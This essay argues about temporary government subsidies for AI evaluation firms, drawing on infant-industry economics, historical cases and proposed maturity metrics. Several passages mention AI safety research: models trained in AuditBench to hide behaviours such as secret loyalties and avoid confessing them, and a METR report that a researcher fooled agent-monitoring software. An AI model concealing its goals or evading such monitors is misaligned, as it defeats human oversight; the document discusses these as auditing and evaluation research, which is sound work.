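Under this procedure, new firms can qualify without having past clients, and they get paid practice once they do. For closed frontier models, the procedure would still need the developers' agreement, though a mandate or a compulsory levy could replace that.

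The seventh step is the weakest. When the two firms disagree, officials must decide which is right, possibly knowing no more than they did at the start. Agreement can also be misleading. Suppose each firm finds 60% of serious flaws. If the flaws one firm misses are unrelated to those the other misses, together they find 84%. But if they trained in the same places and use the same methods, they may miss the same flaws, and the second test will confirm a clean report that is wrong. The second firm should therefore come from a different professional circle, which may be hard to arrange in such a small field. Officials can also plant flaws in the systems they send out for repeat testing, but only flaws of a kind that somebody has already thought of.

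## Why temporary support often lasts, and what past industries show

Even a government that chooses good firms must still decide when to stop paying them. In the base example, the government covers the young firm's losses for three years and then stops. By year 4 the firm may still be losing money, and the minister who announced the schedule may have left office.

### Lobbying and expected rescues

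A subsidy is worth a lot to the few firms that receive it and costs each taxpayer very little. The firms therefore campaign to keep it, and hardly anyone campaigns against it. *Infant Industry and Political Economy of Trade Protection* (Xu, 2006) models a government that cares about political contributions as well as national welfare. In the model, the tariff protecting a young high-tech industry falls at first but later rises again.

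The American duty on tinplate followed a similar path. Congress set it at 2.2 cents a pound in 1890, cut it to 1.2 cents in 1894 and raised it to 1.5 cents in 1897, though American producers were well established by then. Changes in the party controlling Congress explain much of this rise and fall in the duty, so the case illustrates Xu's model but doesn't really test it.

Governments also often help the wrong industries. Beason and Weinstein (1996) found that Japan gave the most protection and the most subsidised capital to declining industries. In Indonesia, Mobarak and Purbasari (2006) found that politically connected firms were more likely to get import licences and exporters were less likely.

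Most evaluation firms are too small to lobby like steelmakers. But AI developers might lobby to keep the subsidy, because Congress has less reason to impose a levy on them while taxpayers are paying for evaluations.

Support can also last because firms expect a rescue. Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai described how state-owned factories did little to control costs when they knew the government would cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint.

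Suppose outsiders gain $0.4m from each of the invented firm's 20 evaluations a year. The firm has neglected its tools and training, so in year 4 an evaluation still costs it $1.0m. Without another $6m from the government, the firm will close and outsiders will lose benefits worth $8m a year, so a government that cares only about the public will pay. The managers could have foreseen this in year 1, so they had little reason to cut costs.

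### A deadline that both sides would rather postpone

*Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game* (Matsuyama, 1990) examines whether a deadline can solve this problem. In the game, a government protects a firm and threatens to open the market later, hoping the threat will make the firm invest. The game has no final round, and each side sees what the other does.

Matsuyama found a pair of strategies, one for the government and one for the firm, under which protection lasts exactly as long as it should. Each side expects the other to keep to the timetable, and neither can gain by departing from it alone. But if the deadline arrives and the firm hasn't invested, both sides may prefer a new deadline to the damage of opening the market, so the plan is not what game theorists call "renegotiation-proof". The firm can then safely ignore the first deadline if it expects a second.

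Such doubts can reverse the usual advice about how large the first subsidy should be. In *Time Consistency, Learning by Doing and Infant-Industry Protection*, Leahy and Neary (1994) modelled competition between a few firms that learn by producing. Faster learning justifies a larger first subsidy if the government can commit to its future subsidies, but a smaller one if it can't. They showed this only for linear demand, where sales fall by the same amount for each dollar added to the price.

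The government may not know when a firm is ready to compete without support. *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection* (Ravikumar, Riezman and Zhang, 2022) models an industry whose cost falls to the foreign level in a single drop that only the industry can observe. The industry has a reason to hide the drop, because reporting it ends the subsidies. The best policy in the model therefore pays the industry to report the drop, pays more for an earlier report, and supports less output over time.

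The chance that the jump has happened by year t is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−Π(t)), where Π(t) = ∫ π(q(s)) ds, from s = 0 to s = t

Here q(s) is the industry's output at time s, and π(q) is the yearly rate at which the jump tends to happen, which rises with output. If support keeps output steady and π is 0.2, the chance that the jump has happened is 63% after five years and 86% after ten, and it approaches 100% over time. If shrinking support halves π every three and a half years, the chance never gets past about 64%.

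In Ravikumar and colleagues' model, the industry may never mature even under the best plan. A steadier plan would eventually succeed for certain, but it costs so much that society would be worse off. One industry's failure therefore doesn't show that the government's policy was badly designed.

But the government would find it hard to keep to the better plan. Generous support in year 5 is harmful partly because firms that expect it will be slow to report progress in years 1 to 4. By year 5 that harm has already happened, and the government would like to start again with the generous terms of year 1. It could carry out the plan by paying a single sum at the start, requiring a minimum output and paying nothing more. For an evaluation firm, officials would also have to check quality, or the firm could meet its quota with cursory tests.

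### When the state can't do without the firm

The state's own need for evaluations is probably the hardest of these pressures to resist. Even if nobody lobbies, it makes the state more likely to rescue failing firms and makes a deadline for ending support less believable.

A government that loses the only outside team that knows how to examine a developer's internal AI agents can't quickly buy that knowledge elsewhere, whereas it can import cloth if a cotton mill closes. New staff would need time to learn the work, and the models would change in the meantime. Laws can increase the government's dependence on such a team. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the only licensed IVO ran out of money, the government would have to rescue it or leave the largest developers without a verifier.

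The audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, leaving four firms to audit most large American companies. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted that it had helped clients evade tax. Prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial if it paid $456m and met other conditions. Many observers thought the prosecutors made the deal because they were afraid of losing another big auditor.

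A second capable firm would make the deadline more believable. In the example, suppose a rival can do the same 20 evaluations for $0.7m each, which is what customers pay. The government could then let the first firm close, and outsiders would still get their $8m of benefits. It could also keep a state team ready to take over. But either backup has to be in place before the crisis, and frontier developers may not buy enough evaluations to give two specialist firms regular work.

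### What happened to protected industries

The table summarises eight cases. The second column corresponds roughly to the Mill test and the third to the Bastable test.

| Industry and main period | Could it compete in the end? | Did the gains exceed the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish manufacturing, 1963–76 | Unclear | Disputed |
| US steel rails, from the 1860s | Yes | Yes, by a little |
| US tinplate, from 1890 | Yes | No |
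| Japanese semiconductors | Yes | No |
| Brazilian microcomputers, 1980s | No | No |
| Danish wind turbines | Yes | Yes, including environmental benefits |
| French cotton spinning, from 1806 | Yes, in the north | Not measured |
| South Korean heavy industry, 1973–79 | Yes | Yes, according to one estimate |

Krueger and Tuncer (1982) compared protection with productivity growth across Turkish industries and found no support for the infant-industry argument, but they applied no statistical tests. Ann Harrison (1994) tested the same data and found that productivity had grown significantly faster in the more protected industries. Krueger and Tuncer replied that the difference was too small to make protection worthwhile. Both sides could be right, since an industry can improve under protection without improving enough to repay the cost of protecting it. The correlation also doesn't show that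 protection caused the improvement.

*Infant Industry Protection in the Steel Rail Industry* (Head, 1994) estimated demand and production costs for American steel rails, then simulated what would have happened under free trade. Producers learned a lot from practice, but the tariff left rail users worse off in both the short and the long run. The country's overall gain was fairly small. Congress removed the tariff some decades after imposing it.

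Irwin studied what the American tinplate industry did with and without strong tariff protection. Tinplate is iron or steel sheet coated with tin. In 1864 Congress set a duty worth more than 50% of its price, but the Treasury decided that a clerk had misplaced a comma and applied a duty of 15% instead. American firms made hardly any tinplate until the tariff of 1890 gave them strong protection.

Irwin used data from 1869 to 1913 to estimate how tariffs, British profit margins, market size and the price of American iron affected whether the United States produced tinplate. Lack of experience was only a modest handicap. The high price of iron mattered much more, and it was falling anyway. Irwin estimated that if American tinplate makers could have bought iron at the British price, the industry would have existed for most of the late nineteenth century. Lack of access may hold back an evaluation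 firm in the same way.

Under the 1890 law, the duty on tinplate would end in October 1897 unless American output had reached a third of imports in at least one of the preceding years. Producers easily met this condition, so it is unknown whether Congress would have let the duty end. The condition was also a poor test of the industry's maturity, because firms could meet it while still relying on the duty.

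Baldwin and Krugman (1986) simulated Japan's semiconductor industry and found that it needed a protected home market to compete internationally, but that Japanese consumers lost more than the country gained. Luzio and Greenstein (1995) found that the productivity of Brazil's protected microcomputer makers rose quickly but never caught up with the world's best, which was also improving. Protection cost the country about 20% of what it spent on microcomputers, and the government abandoned it in the early 1990s.

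*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses the Napoleonic Wars as a natural experiment. Napoleon blockaded British goods in 1806, but smugglers could still bring them into France. The war disrupted some trade routes more than others, which gave northern France more protection than the south. Juhász compared the number of cotton spindles in each region with the disruption to its trade with Britain, and found that mechanised spinning grew more in the better-protected regions.

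Northern producers remained competitive abroad after the blockade. In the 2015 version of *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász also reported higher labour productivity among spinning firms in regions that had gained more spinning capacity. Those regions had higher industrial value added per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. These regional comparisons are good evidence that temporary protection can have lasting effects, but they don't show whether France as a whole gained more than it lost.

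South Korea supported heavy industry and chemicals from 1973 to 1979 with tax incentives, cheap loans and new industrial complexes. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) used the start and end of the programme to measure its effects. The targeted industries expanded and became more competitive, and industries that bought their products also benefited. The benefits lasted after the support ended.

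Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, found that subsidised firms grew faster for 30 years after the payments stopped. VoxEU's *When industrial policy worked* puts the effect of an average subsidy at 8.6% higher annual sales growth between 1982 and 2009. Choi and Levchenko's model of the economy implied that national welfare would have been 3–4% lower without the subsidies, with most of the difference coming from learning by doing.

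According to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Industrial Policy*, another Korean study found that output and labour productivity grew faster in the targeted industries and regions, but the misallocation of resources across firms worsened, meaning that too much capital or labour went to firms that used it less productively. NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* explains that both this study and Choi and Levchenko's compared targeted industries in the favoured regions with other industries or regions. Such comparisons can overstate the national gain if the favoured firms grew by drawing workers and credit away from the rest.

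Denmark supported its wind turbine industry without tariffs. According to Jensen, in *International Trade in Infant Industries*, the government subsidised research and buyers and helped create a market for wind-generated electricity. Danish firms began exporting almost at once. Hansen, Jensen and Madsen (2003) found that the benefits, including environmental ones, exceeded the costs. But similar ambitions don't always work. Several European governments strongly emphasised solar panels, and Jensen notes that Chinese firms gradually took over the supply.

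### How far factories are a guide

The French spinners were learning a technique that British mills already used, whereas Brazil's computer makers were trying to match machines that kept improving. Firms that test frontier AI are closer to the Brazilian position. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász warned that infant-industry arguments work only for countries that are behind the technology frontier. A new auditor can learn from METR, but METR has few, if any, more advanced evaluators to copy.

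The successes also depended on diagnosing the problem correctly and keeping the cost down. American tinplate makers were held back mainly by expensive iron, so a high tariff was a clumsy remedy. Japan's protected chipmakers became competitive, but at too high a cost to consumers. A subsidy to evaluation firms could avoid some of that cost because it needn't raise customers' prices. The failures of tariffs are therefore weaker evidence against grants than they first appear.

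The French and South Korean cases show that some industries can keep growing after support ends, but not that a government can stop paying on a date it chose years earlier. In France, the blockade ended as Napoleon lost the war. South Korea's programme ended after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979.

*Protectionism in one country*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts Canada's tariffs of 1879 to 1895 as another success but says the result may be peculiar to that period. Testing also poses a problem that more examples from manufacturing would not resolve. A foreign buyer of Danish turbines can see whether they produce electricity, so exports are fairly good evidence that the makers have become competent. An AI developer might buy an evaluation because it is lenient, so rising sales give a government much weaker evidence that an evaluation firm is competent.

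### Product testing, financial audit and security testing

Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, began in Chicago in 1894. Its founder, William Henry Merrill, had inspected electrical installations for insurers at the 1893 World's Fair. Insurers supported his laboratory because they had to pay for damage from fires caused by faulty equipment. Manufacturers increasingly paid to have their products tested, and after roughly two decades their fees could cover the laboratory's costs.

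Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is close to an example of a successful infant industry, except that insurers, not taxpayers, paid for its early years. Insurers had a direct interest in accurate tests, and UL had thousands of manufacturers as potential customers, so losing one mattered little. AI insurers have much less experience of losses, and frontier evaluators have only a handful of customers. UL could also test one product design and approve many identical copies, whereas an AI developer may change its model soon after a test.

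UL later benefited from laws as well. Local electrical codes encouraged the use of approved equipment, and federal workplace rules eventually required approval of many products. Those rules at first named UL and another laboratory, Factory Mutual. In 1988 the government kept the approval requirement but opened the work to other qualified laboratories, so the original two were no longer guaranteed all the business.

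Financial audit depends more on the law, but part of the demand came from shareholders and lenders who wanted some protection against dishonest managers. Britain required company audits in 1844, dropped the general requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900. In the United States, the economist George Benston found that independent accountants audited 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, several years before federal law required it.

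Smaller companies have less need to reassure distant shareholders, so when Britain began exempting some of them from compulsory audits in 1994, many stopped buying audits. Auditors were as skilled as before, but they lost customers who had bought audits because the law required them.

Governments helped create the market for security testing. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency evaluated commercial computer systems itself, without charging vendors. The process was slow, and in the 1990s the government moved this work to approved commercial laboratories, which vendors paid. Since 1995 private laboratories have also tested cryptographic products against a federal standard, while American and Canadian officials check their reports. Vendors pay for these tests because they want to sell to the government.

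Britain's CHECK scheme approves companies to test the security of public-sector systems, and their testers can use the same skills when they work for banks or other private customers. It is hard to say how much of the security-testing industry's growth came from such schemes, since the threat of hacking also gave companies good reason to hire testers. But the schemes gave testing firms customers and practice without promising to cover their losses.

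This route would suit AI systems that governments buy for their own offices, since a government can make testing a condition of purchase. It is less certain to work for the riskiest frontier tests. A developer that considers those tests intrusive may give up a public contract rather than accept them, and a government that badly wants the developer's model may waive the condition.

### Four kinds of dependence

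An evaluation firm can stop receiving grants and still rely heavily on one source of money. The temptations it faces depend on what that source is.

| Main source of income | Who can end it | What the firm may do to keep it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grants | A ministry or legislature | Propose whatever officials like to fund | Britain's teams developing bias audits |
| A legal mandate | A legislature | Lobby against repeal or new competitors | Auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
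| One large customer | That customer | Soften its findings or accept limits on publication | Accenture's new evaluation practice, at first |
| Philanthropy | A few donors | Favour the risks that donors worry about | METR |

An evaluation firm can appear to have matured because it no longer needs a subsidy, even though it has become less independent. Suppose the government ends a firm's $6m grant and a frontier developer replaces the money with a large contract. The firm no longer needs taxpayers' money, but it now has a strong reason to please the company it evaluates.

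An audit firm that depends on a legal mandate is usually safer than one that depends on a single customer, because no one customer can end its work. This advantage is small if the law covers only a few developers and lets them choose their auditors, as clients chose their credit rating agencies before 2008. Philanthropy protects METR from pressure from customers, but its donors can change their priorities. Several firms may also rely on the same few donors, and could then lose funding at the same time.

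Stein and colleagues recommend paying state institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public budgets and industry fees. This would make it harder for one payer to control or close a firm, but it would also make the firm's dependence harder to see, especially if its annual accounts reported income from grants, required audits and advisory work as one figure.

### When the payment should never end

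If an evaluation firm's tests keep benefiting outsiders by more than the subsidy costs, the subsidy is worth paying permanently. Calling it temporary would be a mistake, because each renewal would then look like a sign that the firm had failed.

Ravikumar and colleagues assume in their model that imports harm society, so support can end once domestic firms are competitive. If they had assumed instead that domestic production itself benefits society, the best policy would have been a permanent subsidy.

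The objection is that every industry can claim such a benefit. Farmers can point to food security, steelmakers to national defence and shipbuilders to both. In 1954 the United States began supporting wool and mohair producers, partly because the armed forces needed wool for uniforms. The government removed wool from its list of strategic materials in 1960, but the payments continued for another 35 years. Congress restored support for both fibres in 2002.

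One answer is for the government to pay for evaluations and audits and let any qualified supplier provide them. If the purpose is to protect people from dangerous AI systems, it shouldn't matter whether METR, a new firm or a state institute does the test, provided the work is equally good and independent. A minister who insists that a particular firm must survive is protecting the firm instead of serving that purpose. Paying for the work also lets the government replace a bad supplier without giving up the tests.

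This answer is less secure for AI evaluation than for a fire brigade, because officials can count fires and estimate the damage firefighters prevent, but they rarely know what would have happened if nobody had tested an AI model. The invented firm's subsidy is worth paying if outsiders gain $0.4m from each evaluation, but not if they gain $0.2m. With so little evidence, officials who want to keep paying can choose the higher figure.

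## How to tell whether the firms are growing up

A firm that gets a subsidy because it is young has a reason to go on looking young, and its managers know its costs better than the officials who pay. In the 2022 version of their model, Ravikumar and colleagues describe a business that overstates its costs by recording big-screen televisions as production equipment. An evaluation firm could do this more easily, because salaries are probably its largest expense. A researcher who spends Monday on an evaluation and Tuesday on paid advice can book both days to the evaluation.

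### Paying a firm to admit that it has matured

The model appears in a 2022 working paper from CESifo, a research network in Munich, and in a 2025 revision from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In the model, only the industry can see when its cost falls to the foreign level. The government knows the initial cost gap, c per unit, and how much the industry produces, and it can commit to a plan.

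In the 2025 revision, Ravikumar and colleagues show that the government should cover the gap on every unit until the industry reports that it has closed, and then pay a single reward:

M(t) = ∫ c q(s) e^(−r(s − t)) ds, from s = t to infinity

M(t) is the reward for reporting at time t, q(s) is the output that the government planned to support at a later time s, and r is the interest rate. The last factor converts later payments into their value at time t. The reward therefore equals what the industry would have collected by hiding its progress, so it gains nothing by doing so. It also gains nothing by reporting too early, because it would then have to keep producing at its own expense.

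Suppose the government plans to support 20 evaluations in year 1, 15 in year 2, 10 in year 3 and 5 in year 4, at $0.3m each. Ignoring interest, the plan costs $15m. A firm that reports at the end of year 1 that it has matured has received $6m and gets the remaining $9m as a reward. If it waits until the end of year 3, it has received $13.5m and gets $1.5m. A firm that never matures also collects $15m. Since the total is always the same, a single payment at the start works just as well.

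This also explains why the planned support shrinks. The government pays the full amount for year 4 whatever happens, but the money funds learning only if the firm is still immature by then. If the chance of that is 40%, there is a 60% chance that the money only rewards the firm for being honest.

If officials could see the industry's costs, they would need no reward. The best policy would then support a larger, constant output until the gap closed, and the industry would be certain to pass the Mill test eventually. With hidden costs, the chance that it ever passes under the best policy is only

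(c̄ − c) / c̄, where c̄ = g + pB/r

Here c̄ is the starting gap above which no support is worthwhile. It depends on what outsiders gain from the first unit of output (g), how much that unit adds to the chance that the gap closes (p), and what outsiders gain each year once the industry is at full scale (B). Suppose the first evaluation is worth $0.1m to outsiders and adds one percentage point to the chance that the gap closes, and the full yearly gain is $2m. At 5% interest, c̄ is $0.5m. A firm that starts with a gap of $0.3m has a 40% chance of ever maturing. Because its gap is below c̄, the government would be right to support it, even though it would probably never become self-supporting.

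A tight budget further lowers the chance of maturing. In the 2022 version of the model, a government that has to choose between industries multiplies each industry's gap by the value of a dollar of its budget in other uses. If that value is $1.50, the $0.3m gap counts as $0.45m, and the chance falls to 10%.

The 2025 revision replaces the assumption that imports do harm with the assumption that domestic output benefits others up to a certain level. Under the new assumption, support still ends once the industry is competitive. Ravikumar and colleagues also simulated an industry with an intermediate cost level and got broadly the same results.

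The model assumes that an industry stays mature once it has matured. This fits AI evaluation badly, because an evaluation firm's costs can rise again when new AI systems make its tests obsolete. The comparison between visible and hidden costs is still useful. A government that can check a firm's progress for itself has less need to pay for an honest report, so it should be willing to spend a fair amount on measurement.

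### The self-support ratio

A firm's self-support ratio is its income from evaluations and audits, excluding grants and advisory work, divided by the full cost of those evaluations and audits.

| Source of income | $m |
|---|---|
| Grants | 8 |
| Audits that the law requires | 5 |
| Evaluations that customers choose to buy | 4 |
| Advice | 3 |

The firm can call itself 60% self-funded, because $12m of its $20m income doesn't come from grants. Its evaluations and audits cost $17m, which makes its self-support ratio 53% ($9m divided by $17m), or 24% without the mandated audits ($4m divided by $17m).

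All of these figures are accurate, but the 60% is the least useful because it includes advice and leaves out what the evaluations cost. The 53% shows how far the firm is from covering its costs under present law, and the 24% shows how exposed it would be if the legislature repealed the mandate. A government that accepts mandated work as a sign of maturity should judge the firm on the 53%, but should also ask for the 24%.

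Managers can raise the ratio without improving anything. If they book $2m of rent and salaries to advice instead of evaluations, it rises to 60%. If a friendly developer pays $2m too much for an evaluation and $2m too little for advice, it rises to 65%. Cutting $4m of research that the firm publishes for free would raise it to 69%, but leave the public worse off.

Gifts in kind also distort the ratio. An accurate calculation would include the free model access that METR gets from developers, valued at the price other customers pay.

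A firm applying for another grant will tend to overstate the cost of its evaluations, and one that wants to look independent will understate it. Officials can guard against both by setting the accounting rules before the first payment and having an outside accountant check the time sheets.

### The cost of comparable work

Ideally, officials would measure learning by comparing what the same evaluation costs in different years, but evaluators rarely do the same job twice. If one of the embedded projects that Apollo Research now favours costs three times as much as an old test of a finished model, officials can't tell from those costs whether Apollo has become more efficient.

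Statisticians who track consumer prices have a similar problem when shops replace old products with new ones. They deal with it by comparing prices in a period when both are on sale. An evaluation firm could do the same with jobs:

| Job | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test an assistant that writes emails | $1.0m | $0.8m | – |
| Test an assistant that also makes payments | – | $1.2m | $0.9m |

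The cost of the first job fell by 20% and that of the second by 25%. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.75 gives 0.6, so comparable work has become 40% cheaper, although the firm's typical bill has fallen only from $1.0m to $0.9m. But somebody has to pay $0.8m in year 3 for a test that may have no other use. Repeating only a small part of the old job would be cheaper but less exact.

Even a clean 40% fall in costs doesn't prove that the firm learned by practising, since better AI assistants may have caused most of it. To test this, officials could give the same job and software to a competent team with no experience of this work. If the newcomers need $1.4m in year 5 and the experienced firm needs $0.9m, experience lowers costs. If the newcomers need only $0.95m, experience makes little difference, unless they kept costs down by using methods that the experienced firm had published. In that case the subsidy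 has done what it was meant to do, so officials need to know what the newcomers read.

### Counting planted flaws

A cheaper evaluation is no improvement if it misses more. A seeded test, in which a firm looks for planted flaws, can check for this. Suppose a firm finds 20 of 50 in year 1 and 30 of 50 in year 3, a gain of 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far such a gain would typically vary by luck, is

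√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 39, so the firm may have improved enormously or hardly at all. This is weak evidence of learning. Halving the standard error would take about 200 flaws in each year.

The formula also treats every flaw as an independent trial. If officials plant ten flaws in each of five models, a firm that understands one model well will find several of its flaws. A correlation of only 0.1 between results for flaws in the same model raises the standard error to about 13.5 points, and the confidence interval then includes zero.

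A bigger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing it. They then had an AI agent investigate each model. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The same agent with the same tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it instead of from examples. A change in how officials plant the flaws could therefore produce a larger gain than the 20 points in the example, even if the firms became no more skilled.

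The scoring in AuditBench was also generous, because the agent made ten guesses per attempt and needed only one to be correct. That is fine for comparing tools, but a firm with a grant at stake could pass by listing every flaw it could think of. A test of firms should include some systems without flaws and count false alarms.

Officials also have to check that the flaws are there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes screening thirteen AuditBench models before use. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The paper reports results for seven. If 10 of the 50 flaws in the example were never actually present, a firm that found 30 would have found three-quarters of the real ones.

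Good practice already exists on a small scale. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports the result for every planted flaw, using judging rules fixed before any model was trained. Eight of the flaws reversed the effect of a factor such as age or drowsiness on a patient's predicted outcome. The AI auditor found seven of these in all three attempts and missed the eighth every time. The missed flaw changed predictions the least, which a score of 88% alone would have hidden. An audit script found all eight. Officials who test a firm might likewise check whether a simple script would have done just as well.

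People try harder when they know someone is testing them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as forensic laboratories sometimes do. This could work for audits of ordinary business software, but it would be much harder for frontier AI, where an evaluator knows all its customers and would notice an unfamiliar one.

For dangers that nobody knows how to plant in a test system, officials could check whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, as Brundage and colleagues propose. They would have to allow for agreement by chance, because two firms that each pass 90% of systems at random will agree 82% of the time.

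### Customers, rivals and borrowed methods

A count of customers can overstate a firm's independence. If one customer provides 60% of its income and four others provide 10% each, the firm has five customers but depends mostly on one. A better figure is 1 divided by the sum of the squared income shares, which here is 1 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 2.5. Customers that share an owner should count as one. So should a developer and one of its investors if the investor also pays for the evaluation.

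The number of evaluation firms can mislead in the same way. Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member and former chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Both organisations have agreed to assess OpenAI. They may well disagree about what they find, but a government shouldn't assume they are independent of each other without looking further.

New firms are a good sign if they can survive without a grant. A generous subsidy will attract new firms whether or not the industry is maturing, so officials should count those still operating two years after their last payment. Closures are harder to interpret. If the firms that close missed the most planted flaws, customers are probably learning to judge quality. If the best firms close, lenient rivals may be undercutting them. If no firms close, that might only mean that the government rescues any that are failing.

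Reuse of shared methods is the measure closest to Kemp's condition, since it shows whether a firm's learning helps anyone else. Downloads are easy to count but nearly worthless as a measure. It is better to count how many unrelated firms used a method in paid work and how many hours it saved them. Wide use doesn't show that a method is sound, though, since every firm could adopt the same faulty test. Kalkar and colleagues want a method's credibility to rest on evidence of what it can detect.

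### Publishing bad news

An evaluator may keep quiet about a serious problem to avoid upsetting a customer, so it is useful to have evidence that a firm publishes unwelcome findings. METR's latest progress report provides some. It describes how a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the software that watches for misbehaving AI agents, "with modest effort". More reassuringly, METR also reports that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

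METR was also open about how its critical review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report changed. When Anthropic planned to revise the report, METR published its original review and an updated one, listed the differences, and advised readers to rely on the original. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, kept the main criticism.

Rewarding the firm that makes the most such criticisms would have the same drawback as a bounty for each unsafe company caught. Officials would do better to register each evaluation when it begins and check later whether the firm published the result. Suppose a firm completes 20 evaluations and publishes 14, of which two are unfavourable. The firm showed some courage in publishing those two, but the six missing reports could contain anything. Some may be secret for good security reasons, which an official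 with clearance could confirm by reading them.

### A decision table written before the first payment

The government should decide in advance how it will interpret each result, because by year 4 the firms, and probably some officials, will want the subsidy to continue. In the table below, the subsidy is due to shrink each year and end after year 4. The thresholds are illustrative, and a government would have to set its own after measuring where the firms start.

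A firm passes the quality check in years 4 and 6 if it finds at least half of 200 planted flaws, raises few false alarms, and publishes at least 90% of its results, excluding those with an agreed security reason for secrecy.

| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Planted flaws, publication, and a first set of costs | Quality check, self-support ratio, cost of comparable work, benefit to outsiders | The same as in year 4 |
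| Taper | Finds at least 30% of the flaws and publishes at least 90% of results | Passes the quality check, with a ratio of at least 90%; support ends | Passes the quality check, with a ratio of at least 100%; any extension ends |
| Extend once | Not available | Passes the quality check, with a ratio of 60–89% and comparable work at least 25% cheaper; two more years at half the rate | Not available |
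| Change to permanent purchase | Too early to say | Passes the quality check and qualifies for neither row above, but outsiders gain more than the subsidy costs | Passes the quality check, with a ratio below 100%, but outsiders gain more than the subsidy costs |
| Stop | All other cases | All other cases | All other cases |

"Permanent purchase" means the government buys evaluations from whichever qualified supplier makes the best offer, so no firm has a continuing right to the money.

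Officials should collect figures on customer numbers, new firms and reuse every two years, although none of these has a threshold here. A ratio of 100% is less reassuring if one developer provides most of the income. Officials should know well before year 4 whether another firm could take over. They can use the reuse figures to set a separate payment for shared methods.

The firm with the $20m income would not qualify for an extension in year 4, because its ratio of 53% is too low. Its evaluations cost $17m a year and earn $9m. If it passes the quality check, the government should consider buying them permanently, but only if outsiders gain more from them than the $8m difference each year. If the legislature repealed the audit mandate and the firm went on doing the same work, outsiders would have to gain more than $13m a year.

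Using 200 flaws makes these decisions more reliable. A firm that finds only 45% of flaws on average has about a 28% chance of reaching the 50% mark in a test with 50 flaws, but about a 9% chance with 200. Since every applicant can take the same test, a state institute would need to build it only once for each review, and it should replace the flaws afterwards.

The table also tempts firms to stay just below 90%, a problem that Ravikumar and colleagues analysed. Suppose a firm's subsidy has shrunk to $2m a year by year 4 and its ratio is 89%. The extension would give it $1m a year for two years. If it signs one more customer and reaches 90%, it loses the extension's $2m, so it may ask the customer to wait until January. Their remedy would be to pay the same $2m to a firm that reaches 90%. Ministers would find it awkward to give money to a firm that has just shown it can manage without it,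 but otherwise they would be paying firms to stay below 90%.

Brundage and colleagues raise a related worry, Goodhart's law. Once money depends on a measure, people work on the measure instead of what it stands for. Using several measures helps, because a firm that lowers its costs by doing less thorough work should find fewer planted flaws. It also helps if the testers don't work for the ministry that announced the subsidy, because that ministry has reasons to want to see progress.

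The benefit to outsiders is the least reliable figure in the table, because nobody can observe the accidents that an evaluation prevented. An outside body should publish an estimate of this benefit, with a range, before anyone knows which firms will depend on the estimate. If the subsidy is worthwhile only at the top of the range, the government should end it.

### What public evidence can fill in today

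No government has run a scheme like this for evaluation firms, so the present evidence amounts to an incomplete starting point.

| Measure | Public evidence in December 2026 | State of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Self-support ratio | METR and Epoch AI live mainly on donations; Apollo Research charges fees but publishes no ratio | Partly filled |
| Cost of comparable work | Single figures for different jobs | Empty |
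| Planted flaws found | Results for AI agents, none for named firms | Empty |
| Independent customers | Some names, no shares of income | Partly filled |
| Entry and exit | Several new firms, no record of survival without support | Mostly empty |
| Reuse of methods | Shared software in daily use, no figures for hours saved | Partly filled |
| Publication of bad news | Several examples, no register of unpublished work | Partly filled |
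| Benefit to outsiders | No estimate | Empty |

METR relies almost entirely on donors, so its self-support ratio must be close to zero. Its operating budget was around $8.2m in 2025, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of non-profits. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but none of them has paid it.

Epoch AI, a research group that builds tests of AI models, is also getting no closer to supporting itself. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a general grant of $8.5m from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and another of $22.7m in October 2026. The larger grant may reflect better work and will allow more of it, but the group still relies mainly on donors.

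If METR entered the scheme under its present policy, its ratio would rule out both tapering and an extension in year 4. The government would then have to pay for METR's work permanently or stop funding it, however good the work was. It would be more honest to make that choice at the start and keep METR out of a programme meant for firms that intend to live on fees.

For the firms that do intend to, the evidence doesn't support any of the decisions due in year 4. The two measures that would show learning most directly have no data, and the table can't be used without them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for public reports, at least every quarter, on the quantity and quality of audits. They suggested that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for them, though reports on auditors would be less credible if the audited companies funded them.

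A government could collect some of this data within a year without any developer's permission. It could make cost records a condition of every grant, and plant flaws in open-weight models and invite firms to look for them. Finding out how much of each firm's income comes from each customer would take longer, because contracts often keep those figures confidential. Estimating how much the public gains from the testing may take longer than the subsidy is supposed to last.
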